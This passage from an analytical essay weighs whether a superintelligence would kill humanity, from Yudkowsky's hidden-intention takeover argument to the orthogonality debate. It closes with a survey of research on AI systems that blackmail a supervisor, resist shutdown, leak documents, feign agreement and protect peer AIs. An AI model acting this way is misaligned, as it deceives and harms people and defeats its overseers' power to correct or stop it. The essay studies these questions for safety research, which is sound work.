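A commenter replied that the AI would no longer need people once robots could do the repairs, and that free humans would remain a threat to it. The commenter added that the comparison with farming leaves out what happens to animals that aren't useful. There are billions of chickens because people find them useful, but egg farmers kill male chicks at birth because they can't lay eggs.

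An AI that kept humans because they were useful might not keep very many. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, which also asks future AIs to preserve humanity, doubted that its arguments would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living. A rejoinder with the same main title accepted some of the reasons for keeping humans, but noted that they don't require an AI to keep anything like the present number. A few thousand trained technicians might be enough to restart a data centre.

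### Humans as makers of a rival

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, thinks a superintelligence would kill us out of concern for its own future. In a written discussion in 2021, he argued that killing us would be the obvious way to stop people from building another superintelligence, and probably the one that takes the fewest resources.

He expects the AI to hide its intentions until it is almost certain to win. It might wait as its chance of success rose from 90 to 99 per cent and higher, and act only when further delay would lose it more, in galaxies receding beyond its reach, than it would gain in safety. The prime-number AI faces the same trade-off between delay and risk, but here the risk comes from people.

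*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy us. One reason, illustrated by the meadow example, is that the AI could use the resources. Another, from Yudkowsky, is that the AI might want to prevent people from building a competitor, even if it doesn't hate them.

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the AI being able to kill everyone with few resources and almost no risk. He assumes that it would have advanced nanotechnology and could kill everyone within about a second. But an AI that powerful could probably also watch every chip factory and every large computer. It would then have a reason to kill people only if killing them was safer or took fewer resources than watching the factories and computers, and he would need to show that this is the case.

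### Restraint and trade

The AI could protect itself from people without killing them. Turchin recommends that it become indestructible, since it would have no reason to kill anyone over a threat it could survive. The sabotage that Salib describes would also reduce the danger from people, but it would leave humanity unable to decide for itself what technology to build.

In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib also suggested a more peaceful course, which is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully interfere with them. He has in mind AIs whose goals only partly overlap with ours. An AI that could buy electricity and sue a supplier who cut it off would have less need to seize a power station, and it would lose its customers and suppliers if it attacked them.

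Cappelen and colleagues argue that an AI's wish to preserve itself is more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroy AIs, replace them and frustrate their goals. In the comparison above, treating AIs well would reduce t, because the AI would have less to fear from leaving people alone.

But the bargain works only if people can keep their side and the AI has a reason to keep its own. Cappelen and colleagues point out that countries deter one another partly because they are similarly strong, and people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubts that people could ever check whether it would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. Trade therefore seems most promising while an AI still needs something that people can withhold.

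The balance might be different if there were many superintelligences. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which some AIs share human values and others don't. If the AIs bargain, those that share our values receive part of the resources and can use it to keep us alive. The model is less reassuring if the AIs fight, if the hostile ones can easily kill people despite the others' protection, or if making an AI safe also makes it weaker.

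### When an AI would have little reason to bother

Some goals would give an AI almost no reason to manage its extinction risk. An AI that only has to list the primes below a million can finish in a fraction of a second, and after that it doesn't need to survive to achieve its goal. Limiting the task isn't always enough, though. Salib gives the example of an AI that has to clean exactly one room but uses a large share of the world's resources checking again and again for dust. To prevent this, its designers would also have to limit how certain it needs to be that the room is clean.

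Even a longer task may not justify much safety work. Suppose an AI needs ten years to calculate a table of primes, faces the same hazard rate of 10⁻⁴, and doesn't care when it finishes. It has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ceasing to exist before it finishes. Cutting the hazard rate to 10⁻⁶ would remove nearly all of that risk, but if the safety work took more than about ten years, the AI would face more danger while doing it than while finishing the table.

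Bostrom noted that an AI might also not mind which machine pursued its goal. Salib accepts that an AI might gladly make way for a successor that perfectly shared its priorities. It would still have a reason to make sure that some machine kept pursuing the goal, so it would be managing the risk to its goal more than the risk to itself. An AI that counted only the primes it found itself would not have the same reason to make way for a successor.

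A high discount rate makes rare disasters hardly worth preventing, but it has much less effect on near-term threats. Suppose the AI discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that people will permanently destroy it. Ignoring its other risks, its future work is worth 1/(0.10 + 0.05), or about 6.7 years of work done now. Removing the threat would triple that to 20 years, so the AI would accept a delay of up to seven years in its work to do so. The same AI would spend no more than two weeks on the shelters and distant copies that a patient AI would spend a century building. It might do nothing about asteroids but still try very hard to stop an engineer from deleting it next year.

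## Whether an AI would have motives like ours

An AI might do everything it could to stop an engineer from deleting it, as a frightened person would, without feeling fear or wanting anything else that person wants. Whether its motives were like ours would depend on where its motives and ours came from.

### Where human motives come from

Some human motives serve the body. People want food, water, sleep, warmth, sex and relief from pain, and fear keeps them away from things that might injure them. Parents become attached to their children, and friends to each other. Most people also want others to think well of them, are curious about things of no use to them, and have moral feelings such as guilt, gratitude and anger at cheats.

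Natural selection produced these motives without aiming at any of them. Inherited dispositions that led people to raise more children became more common. A liking for ripe fruit could spread even if the people who had it knew nothing about vitamins and didn't want descendants. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, notes that evolution got us to reproduce, on average, through a combination of more immediate rewards, such as those for eating and mating.

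Selection can explain the social motives in much the same way, although those explanations are harder to test. Human babies are helpless for years, and parents who loved theirs probably lost fewer of them. In many small societies, high-ranking men have had more surviving children than low-ranking ones. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

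rb > c

where c is what the help costs the helper, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full sisters r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. So a gene that leads a woman to raise one child fewer in order to help her sister will spread if her sister raises more than two extra children as a result. No woman does this sum. What she inherits is a fondness for her sister.

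A superintelligence would not have this history, which is why LeCun and Zador thought it would have no survival instinct unless someone built one in. Humans, who do share this history, still differ in their final goals. As examples, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* lists saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and the many people who used to enjoy public executions. An AI could therefore have the same motives as some real human and still be very dangerous.

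### Three kinds of likeness

An AI might share our final goals, such as the happiness of a child or the respect of one's peers. Or it might share only our instrumental goals. For example, it might want money, as a shopkeeper does, but use it to buy something no shopkeeper would want.

A superintelligent AI might also have emotional mechanisms like ours. Human fear speeds up the heart, narrows attention and makes us act before we think. It can also persist when we know there is no danger. For example, someone may be certain that a tower's glass floor will hold and still be unable to step on it.

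An AI could have any of these without the others. A nursing AI might want its patient to recover as much as his wife does, but not worry about him. Another AI might have something that worked just like human fear but responded to gaps in a list of primes.

If an AI and a human both want to survive, they may share only an instrumental goal. A prisoner who has lost everything he cared about may still want to live, while an AI with a short list of primes to complete may want to last only until it is done. Until the list is done, both will try to stay alive, and a guard watching them might see no difference. But if the guard offered to destroy each of them and have someone else finish what they had started, the AI might accept and the prisoner might refuse.

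### Whether intelligence limits what an agent can want

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It concerns which combinations are possible and leaves open how likely they are. Bostrom finds support for it in David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire, but he says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

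Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose final goal is to be stupid would not stay highly intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is could do little to pursue it. He sets such goals aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

One of his arguments starts from a machine he calls an Oracle, which accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Engineers could connect an Oracle to an ordinary AI whose goal was to extend a list of primes. The AI would ask the Oracle which of its options would lead to the most primes, then take that option. Together the two machines would have superhuman foresight and an inhuman goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence couldn't have this goal has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle,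 or why it would stop working for an agent that wanted primes.

Armstrong also finds it very unlikely that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. If they did, everyone who tried to build one with a different goal would fail, even if they knew about the problem and did all they could to prevent it. He admits that his argument is weaker against the milder claim that superintelligences could not have some large categories of goals.

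Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support for the thesis in current training methods. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a rule for rewarding what a system does, and training makes the system better at collecting the reward. This works for a great many rules, including pointless ones. Some systems trained on video games, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because doing so earns points. Dung leaves open whether training could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence whatever the reward. A system may also acquire a goal that differs from the reward, as did the AI that collected more keys than it could use.

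### Whether a superintelligence would think better of its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. A program that plays Go superbly but can't consider anything beyond the board has what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. Such a program can have any goal, but it is no threat to humanity. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.

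A system that can step back from the board like this has general intelligence, as we do. Müller and Cannon suggest that it might also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People have thoughts like that, and sometimes change their goals as a result.

Dung replies that an AI could understand morality perfectly without caring about it. It might write an excellent essay on why Go is unimportant and then rob a bank. If all it wants is to win at Go, it has no reason to replace that goal with a better one, because it would then win fewer games.

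When people give up a goal, they usually do so because of another goal they have. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That isn't quite right, since hunger strikers refuse food when they want something else more, such as the release of a friend from prison. An AI with many conflicting goals might revise some of them in the same way, and it would be hard to predict which ones it would keep. The prime-number AI has only one goal, so it would have nothing to weigh against it.

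Even an AI that reflected on ethics might not decide in our favour. Müller and Cannon mention that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they don't advocate this view.

According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motive to do it. If that is right, and if there are objective moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, it would have some motive to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 per cent did so for the view that there are objective moral truths.

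Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That conclusion would not have prevented the deaths.

### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence begins with how hard it is to specify a goal. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would have to know whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long does. It would also need to know whether clips count if nobody could use them because it had turned all the paper and people into more clips. Nobody could answer every such question beforehand, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

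It's not obvious how an agent could learn a final goal. If it checks the goal against some deeper goal, the deeper one was its final goal all along, and if it checks the goal against nothing, the choice is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is coherence, meaning that the AI would look for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

He then argues that this would lead the AI to consider other people's goals. The AI will want its successors to continue its work, and no sharp line separates a later version of itself from a separate machine with the same purpose. By the same reasoning, the AI is a successor of the people who made it, and they are successors of others. It would therefore try to reconcile its own goal with everyone else's, which Petersen thinks is at least very close to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically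 be ethical at about 30 per cent.

Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors to its makers. An agent has a reason to want its successors to share its goal, because they can then help achieve it, but this gives it no reason to adopt the goals of whatever made it. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they still use contraception. Petersen accepts that his argument doesn't cover an AI whose goal is simple enough to write down in advance, which may include an AI built to extend a list of primes.

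In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, about the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel said it was probably true in principle but misleading, because what matters is which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely to occur. He said a random child might not love him, but his own children aren't random, because he raised them. This is a fair point, so we have to look at how an AI might get its motives.

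### Learning motives from human writing

Developers usually train a language model first to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by humans, and then to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the first stage teaches the model to simulate many different characters and that the second draws out and refines one of them. On this view, a user who talks to the assistant is dealing with something like a character in a story. The paper recommends reasoning about the assistant's psychology much as we would about a person's, and adding examples of good AI characters to the training data.

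This would help explain why AI assistants sometimes act like people in ways that nobody intended. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, its assistant Claude expresses joy after solving tricky coding problems and distress when people repeatedly push it to behave unethically. Claude once told the company's employees that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic trains Claude to have a warm manner, but presumably did not train it to claim that it owns clothes.

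A model's expressions of joy are weak evidence of emotional machinery, because a model trained on thousands of novels could write about joy without having anything like it. Stronger evidence would be an internal state that affected the model's behaviour as an emotion does. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported something similar for character traits. They compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, with its activity when it didn't. Adding the difference, which they called a persona vector, to the model's activity made it show more of the trait.

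So these traits correspond to something inside the model that has effects, whatever the model writes about itself. But a tendency to flatter isn't an emotion, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Anthropic also said that the source of such traits is poorly understood and that shaping them is "more of an art than a science".

A model that can play a human character may not share that character's motives, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland. The persona selection model describes the character, but the network that produces the character could have goals of its own. Human writing might also come to have less influence on a model's motives. If a superintelligence gained most of its ability by practising long tasks for rewards, it might develop goals that no character in its training text had.

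Even an AI with motives close to ours might not be reassuring. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models absorb the whole range of human interactions, including the ones we are ashamed of. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's division of human relations into four kinds: sharing within a group, deferring to authority, taking equal turns and trading at a price. Blackmail combines authority and trade, since the blackmailer uses his power to impose terms and names a price.

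They argue that training a model to be polite makes it less likely to use coercion but doesn't remove what it has learned about coercion. They expect the model to use that knowledge when the stakes are high, it has few alternatives and someone threatens to shut it down, and they cite tests in which models resorted to blackmail. But human writing also describes people who refuse to blackmail anyone even when their lives depend on it, so learning from all of it would not determine which kind of person a superintelligence would resemble.

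### Selection among competing AIs

AIs might also come to resemble us by going through something like evolution. If many AIs compete for electricity, chips and customers, and the successful ones make slightly altered copies of themselves, AIs that are good at surviving will become more common. Some might come to protect themselves without any further purpose, as animals do, which would make survival one of their final goals.

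Competition could also favour something like a conscience. Suppose two AIs trade computing time. If both keep their word, each gains 3. If one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing, and if both cheat, each gains 1. In a single trade, each AI gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

But suppose that after each trade there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that an AI always cheats a partner that has cheated it. Staying honest is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, while cheating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14. If the chance of another trade is only 20 per cent, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. With these payoffs, honesty is worth at least as much as cheating if the chance of another trade is at least one half. Human guilt and gratitude may have evolved partly because our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly.

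AIs would compete under very different conditions from our ancestors. An AI that can copy itself in a minute has no infants to care for and no mates to attract. If the copies are identical, their relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule) is 1, so selection would favour a copy that sacrificed itself whenever the other copies gained more than it lost. It might behave towards them more like a cell in a body than like a human sister.

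An AI that is honest with other AIs might still not be honest with us. If a superintelligence could cheat people so thoroughly that they could never retaliate, it would not need to worry about future trades with them. Armstrong treats selection as a way to make AIs less like us. He suggests that people could run societies of fast AIs under many different pressures to produce a wider variety of goals. Selection would produce human motives only if the pressures were similar to the ones that shaped humans.

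### Convergence by reason

Goertzel told Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty", but that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. He does have a mathematical argument that an already compassionate AI with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself.

This is a much weaker result, because someone has to make the AI compassionate first. Similar reasoning also seems to apply to a cruel AI, which would have as much reason to keep its goals as a kind one. In practice, Goertzel wants developers to build compassion in from the start rather than rely on convergence, and he worries that they will be too busy pursuing money and power.

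He also argues that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things. That gives superintelligences a good reason to cooperate with each other, but a weaker one to cooperate with people, who might have few ideas worth sharing. Such cooperation is also a means to an end, so it would not show that the superintelligences cared about anyone.

Goertzel doesn't expect a superintelligence to be much like us in other ways. He thinks people who imagine it accumulating resources or trying to win a game are projecting human motives onto it. He expects it to try both to preserve itself and to grow beyond what it had been, as he thinks all complex self-organising systems do. If so, it might also outgrow compassion.

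### Bach's argument from a shared condition

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach finds something more basic that AIs and people have in common. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, an interview from 2023, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is something that can change the future.
2. Agents change the future in order to survive, which means holding off entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall apart.
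3. An AI agent would have to do the same.
4. So it would be playing the same game as us, perhaps together with us.
5. What agents ought to do follows from the conditions of their existence, and the best agent is the one that plays the longest game.
6. AIs and people could therefore discover purposes that they share.

The second premise is too strong, because a father who dies for his child changes the future, but not in order to survive. The third is true in the sense that any machine needs energy, repairs and a way to get rid of heat to keep running.

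The fourth claim could mean that AIs and people play by the same rules or that they are on the same side. Opponents can share rules, as chess players do. A fox and a rabbit both have to hold off entropy, but the fox does it by eating the rabbit. Bach says that everything we eat, except sunlight, would rather not be eaten. He also compares humanity to a swarm of locusts, which ruin each other because they have the same needs. As he understands it, once enough locusts start to breed and eat as fast as they can, the rest have to do the same, even though they will all go hungry later.

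Bach thinks that agents who expected to be around one another forever would learn to cooperate. The example of the two traders supports him as long as each trader can still reward or punish the other. But a superintelligence that planned for the very long term might not need human cooperation.

The fifth premise also assumes some of what it is meant to prove. Bach gives the example of a parent who has to take a child to the dentist, regardless of what either of them wants. The facts about teeth determine what the parent should do only because the parent already cares about the child.

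Bach doesn't think an AI would automatically share our purposes. He says building one that could requires research that nobody was doing, and that people will first get stupid AI by default. He also thinks AI should align itself with the best possible agent rather than with people, whom he calls transient, and he expects smarter species to follow us. An AI could share his purposes and views and still let humanity die out.

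### Alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have motives very unlike ours. Their argument begins with how developers make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Developers can see that the resulting AI behaves well, but not why it does.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared an AI's drives to the human taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it led people to eat badly once they had invented Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, an AI might be helpful in training because it had come to like some pattern in the replies of satisfied users. Once it was powerful enough, it might produce that pattern without any users.

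In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with a huge mix of preferences would probably have at least one it could never fully satisfy, so it would always have a use for more matter and energy, including ours.

Carlsmith replied to their book in a 2025 essay, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He thinks the comparison with evolution fails in one respect. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. But a language model learns early in its training what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness", so later training can build on those concepts.

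He also thinks that anyone who counts an AI's strange behaviour as evidence of alien drives should count its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence against such drives. At the time, he had not seen AIs misbehave in pursuit of any especially strange goal. They misbehaved mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task.

### How human-like a safe AI needs to be

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs' motives are strange underneath. By "human-like" motives he means motives built on human concepts, which is different from wanting what humans want. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do.

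He accepts that if an AI remakes the world according to its values, a small mistake in them could be disastrous. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. An AI like that mainly has to recognise which actions are unacceptable, and he thinks it could do so without thinking as we do. A program that sorts photographs may recognise cats by features that no person would use and still identify nearly all of them correctly.

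He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, and we can still trust both.

But the danger grows with the number of plans the AI can search. Suppose one dishonest plan in a thousand counts as "schmonest", or honest by the AI's own concept of honesty. If the AI thinks of a single dishonest plan, it will almost certainly reject it, but if it searches through a million, it will find about a thousand it can accept. Carlsmith discusses this danger and points out that it would also apply to an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, which could look for a way to seize power without lying.

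He therefore wants people to limit what AIs can do as well as what they want to do. If there are only a few ways to seize power, an AI might dislike all of them, or might not try because it fears failure. A single insatiable drive would then not be enough to make it attempt a takeover. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they assume taking over would have almost no downside for the AI.

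That assumption is most plausible for a superintelligence. Carlsmith's optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. He says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to stop AIs smarter than us from seeking power. He thinks even a superintelligence that shared our long-term goals exactly would probably take over the world if it could do so easily, because it could then achieve those goals better than we can.

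## What tests of present AI systems show about self-preservation

Researchers have run many tests of how present AI models react to attempts to switch them off, though nobody can yet test a superintelligence this way. Some models resist, and the dispute is mostly about why.

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. In it, a model with access to a fictional company's emails can infer that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

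According to Lawfare, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs even when the only conflict was between their goal and the company's. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for GPT-4.1 and several others.

At least six explanations could account for behaviour like this, and each suggests a different comparison:

| Possible explanation | Change that should reduce the behaviour |
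|---|---|
| The model reasons that it can't reach its goal if it is off | Let it reach the goal first |
| It values its own survival for its own sake | Threaten something other than the model |
| Its instructions are unclear | State which instruction comes first |
| It carries on with a task out of habit | Cancel the task |
| It imitates AIs in stories | Train it on different stories |
| It thinks the situation is a test or a puzzle | Make the situation more realistic |

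### Stopping in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A prompt telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave allowing shutdown priority over every other instruction.

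Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down, so even trying to save its work beforehand counted as resistance.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
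| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that it must comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions. If these models had placed much value on survival for its own sake, the threat to wipe them should have reduced their compliance. Gemini didn't refuse once in 1,000 runs of that version, so its true refusal rate there is probably below 0.3 per cent. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions to follow, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

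A commenter objected that a model might recognize that staying on would help it finish its task, but comply with shutdown only because it gave priority to explicit instructions. One reply was that the goal of finishing the current task would explain all the results, without any general tendency to self-preservation. The commenter answered that this reasoning was already what worried people, since a more capable model would recognize that it applied to many more tasks. The experiment can't settle whether a more capable model would generalize in this way. Its last version eliminated the resistance to shutdown by letting the model finish, but an AI extending an endless list of primes could never finish.

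A model may also refuse to stop because it doubts that the request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) let seven models verify who had sent a stop request. Each test inserted one of six requests at one of ten points in a record drawn from 150 programming tasks and conversations. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on real developers' conversations. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

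Models usually resisted more often when they couldn't check whether a request was genuine. On the second set of tasks, Qwen's rate of resistance was 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 per cent. But doubt can't explain every refusal, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. In one such case, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 put off stopping because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

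The models complied most often when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. This suggests that their refusals had more to do with finishing the work than with staying on, but the cancellation message also left out the order to terminate, so the comparison changed two things. On the first set of tasks, about half of the responses that didn't comply gave no justification. In some of these cases, the model may have continued without any reasoning about whether to stop.

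### Whether the behaviour follows its usefulness

An agent that reasons from a goal should stop taking a forbidden shortcut once the shortcut no longer helps. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with ten models on seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a computer running long enough to submit an analysis. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

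The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the researchers blocked the permitted way of finishing, shortcut use rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was allowed but useless than when it was allowed and useful. Telling the models that the task was critical, or that their existence was at stake, made almost no difference.

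These results fit reasoning from a goal better than they fit habit or a survival instinct. In most of the 83 cases confirmed by a review of the records, the model had tried the permitted route first. But only some of the seven tasks involved shutdown, and the others involved things like money or computing time, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often models act to preserve themselves.

### Whose survival the model protects

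In the most direct comparison, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), models were asked whether a company should replace one AI with a better one. Each model answered as the AI in use, as its possible successor and, in a further version, as a neutral judge. The facts were the same each time, so any change in a model's answer had to come from its role. Models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better, but they were judging a hypothetical choice, and nothing happened to them as a result.

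In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 15 models through 142 scenarios. In each one, a simulated human left the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own mistake. The models showed what the researchers counted as self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

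That count is broad because it includes models that protested and then complied, and models that handed the decision back to the human. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back, which many employers would prefer. In 70 per cent of all the cases, though, the step the human needed never happened. Models often agreed to take it and then didn't, so a researcher who read only the conversation would have missed much of the resistance.

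Zhang and colleagues also built four pairs of scenarios:

| What the model had to do | Self-preservation in one version | In the other |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% if the detector would monitor the model | 7% if it would monitor another AI or a person |
| Take a knowledge test | 24% if a high score would lead to its deletion | 5% if the score changed nothing |
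| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% if it didn't |
| Mark which services a budget cut should spare | 51% if the rules would remove the model | 64% if they would remove an ordinary tool |

In the first two pairs, models acted differently because the result affected them. In the third, they were mostly protecting the clinic. The difference in the fourth could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that models protected themselves more than they protected a tool.

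Changing the threat from permanent deletion to a restricted mode cut the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the required step from 24 to 12 per cent. The share in which models cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. So there seem to be at least two kinds of resistance, one about the model's own fate and one about its task. This doesn't show that any model valued survival for its own sake, since a model may also see its deletion as the end of its work.

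Models also sometimes act to protect other AIs. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another AI, at rates of up to 99 per cent. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the experiment with four models and replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected AIs no more strongly than they protected humans. A general reluctance to cause harm would explain this without any loyalty to other AIs.

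The wording of the prompt may also matter. In four realistic settings, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) found almost no scheming unless they added text urging the model to pursue its goals. Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the peer-preservation study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such text (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

### Agents competing for energy

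Simulated worlds let researchers test for self-preservation without giving an AI a task or ordering it to shut down. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on a grid with scattered sources of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and died if it ran out. The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive.

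Some agents nevertheless attacked others when energy was scarce, at rates that reached more than 80 per cent. In another version, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone. The share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent, because many gave up the task to stay alive.

A drive to complete the task can't explain that last result, since these agents put protecting themselves ahead of the task. Imitation can explain it, because the models were trained on text about many games and simulations, in which players usually try not to die. Repeating the test with the same rules but unfamiliar words, so that agents didn't "die" and energy had a neutral name, would help to show whether imitation is the cause.

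### Whether models are acting out a story

The persona selection model suggests why a language model might play the part of a threatened AI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a similar idea in *Teaching Claude Why*. They suspected that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction usually does. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, as expected if its safety training was attached to the character called Claude.

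The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of these texts was written to address blackmail. In the most successful version, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

This is good evidence that ideas about how AIs behave affect what a model does under threat. It is weaker evidence that imitation was the original cause, because the new documents also taught the model values. Stories of the same length about admirable people, with no AIs in them, would make a better comparison. If they worked equally well, the new documents would have worked by teaching good conduct in general.

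Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can make its test results misleading. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations very different from the training scenarios.

### Whether models know it is a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the threat as part of a game. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. But the model reached these conclusions itself, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Deciding on blackmail might also make a model more inclined to treat the situation as real.

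In the maths experiment, resistance to shutdown seems to have been associated with doubts about the shutdown message. When Google DeepMind's researchers warned Gemini in advance that it must comply with the message, it still failed to do so in 16 per cent of runs. In 89 per cent of those failures, it produced text questioning whether the message was part of the real challenge.

Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by telling models that they were in an evaluation. Self-preservation fell only from 68 to 60 per cent, but being told would not be expected to change much for a model that already believes it is being tested. Kimi K3 and Qwen already called nearly every run a test in their private reasoning, and they still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of runs.

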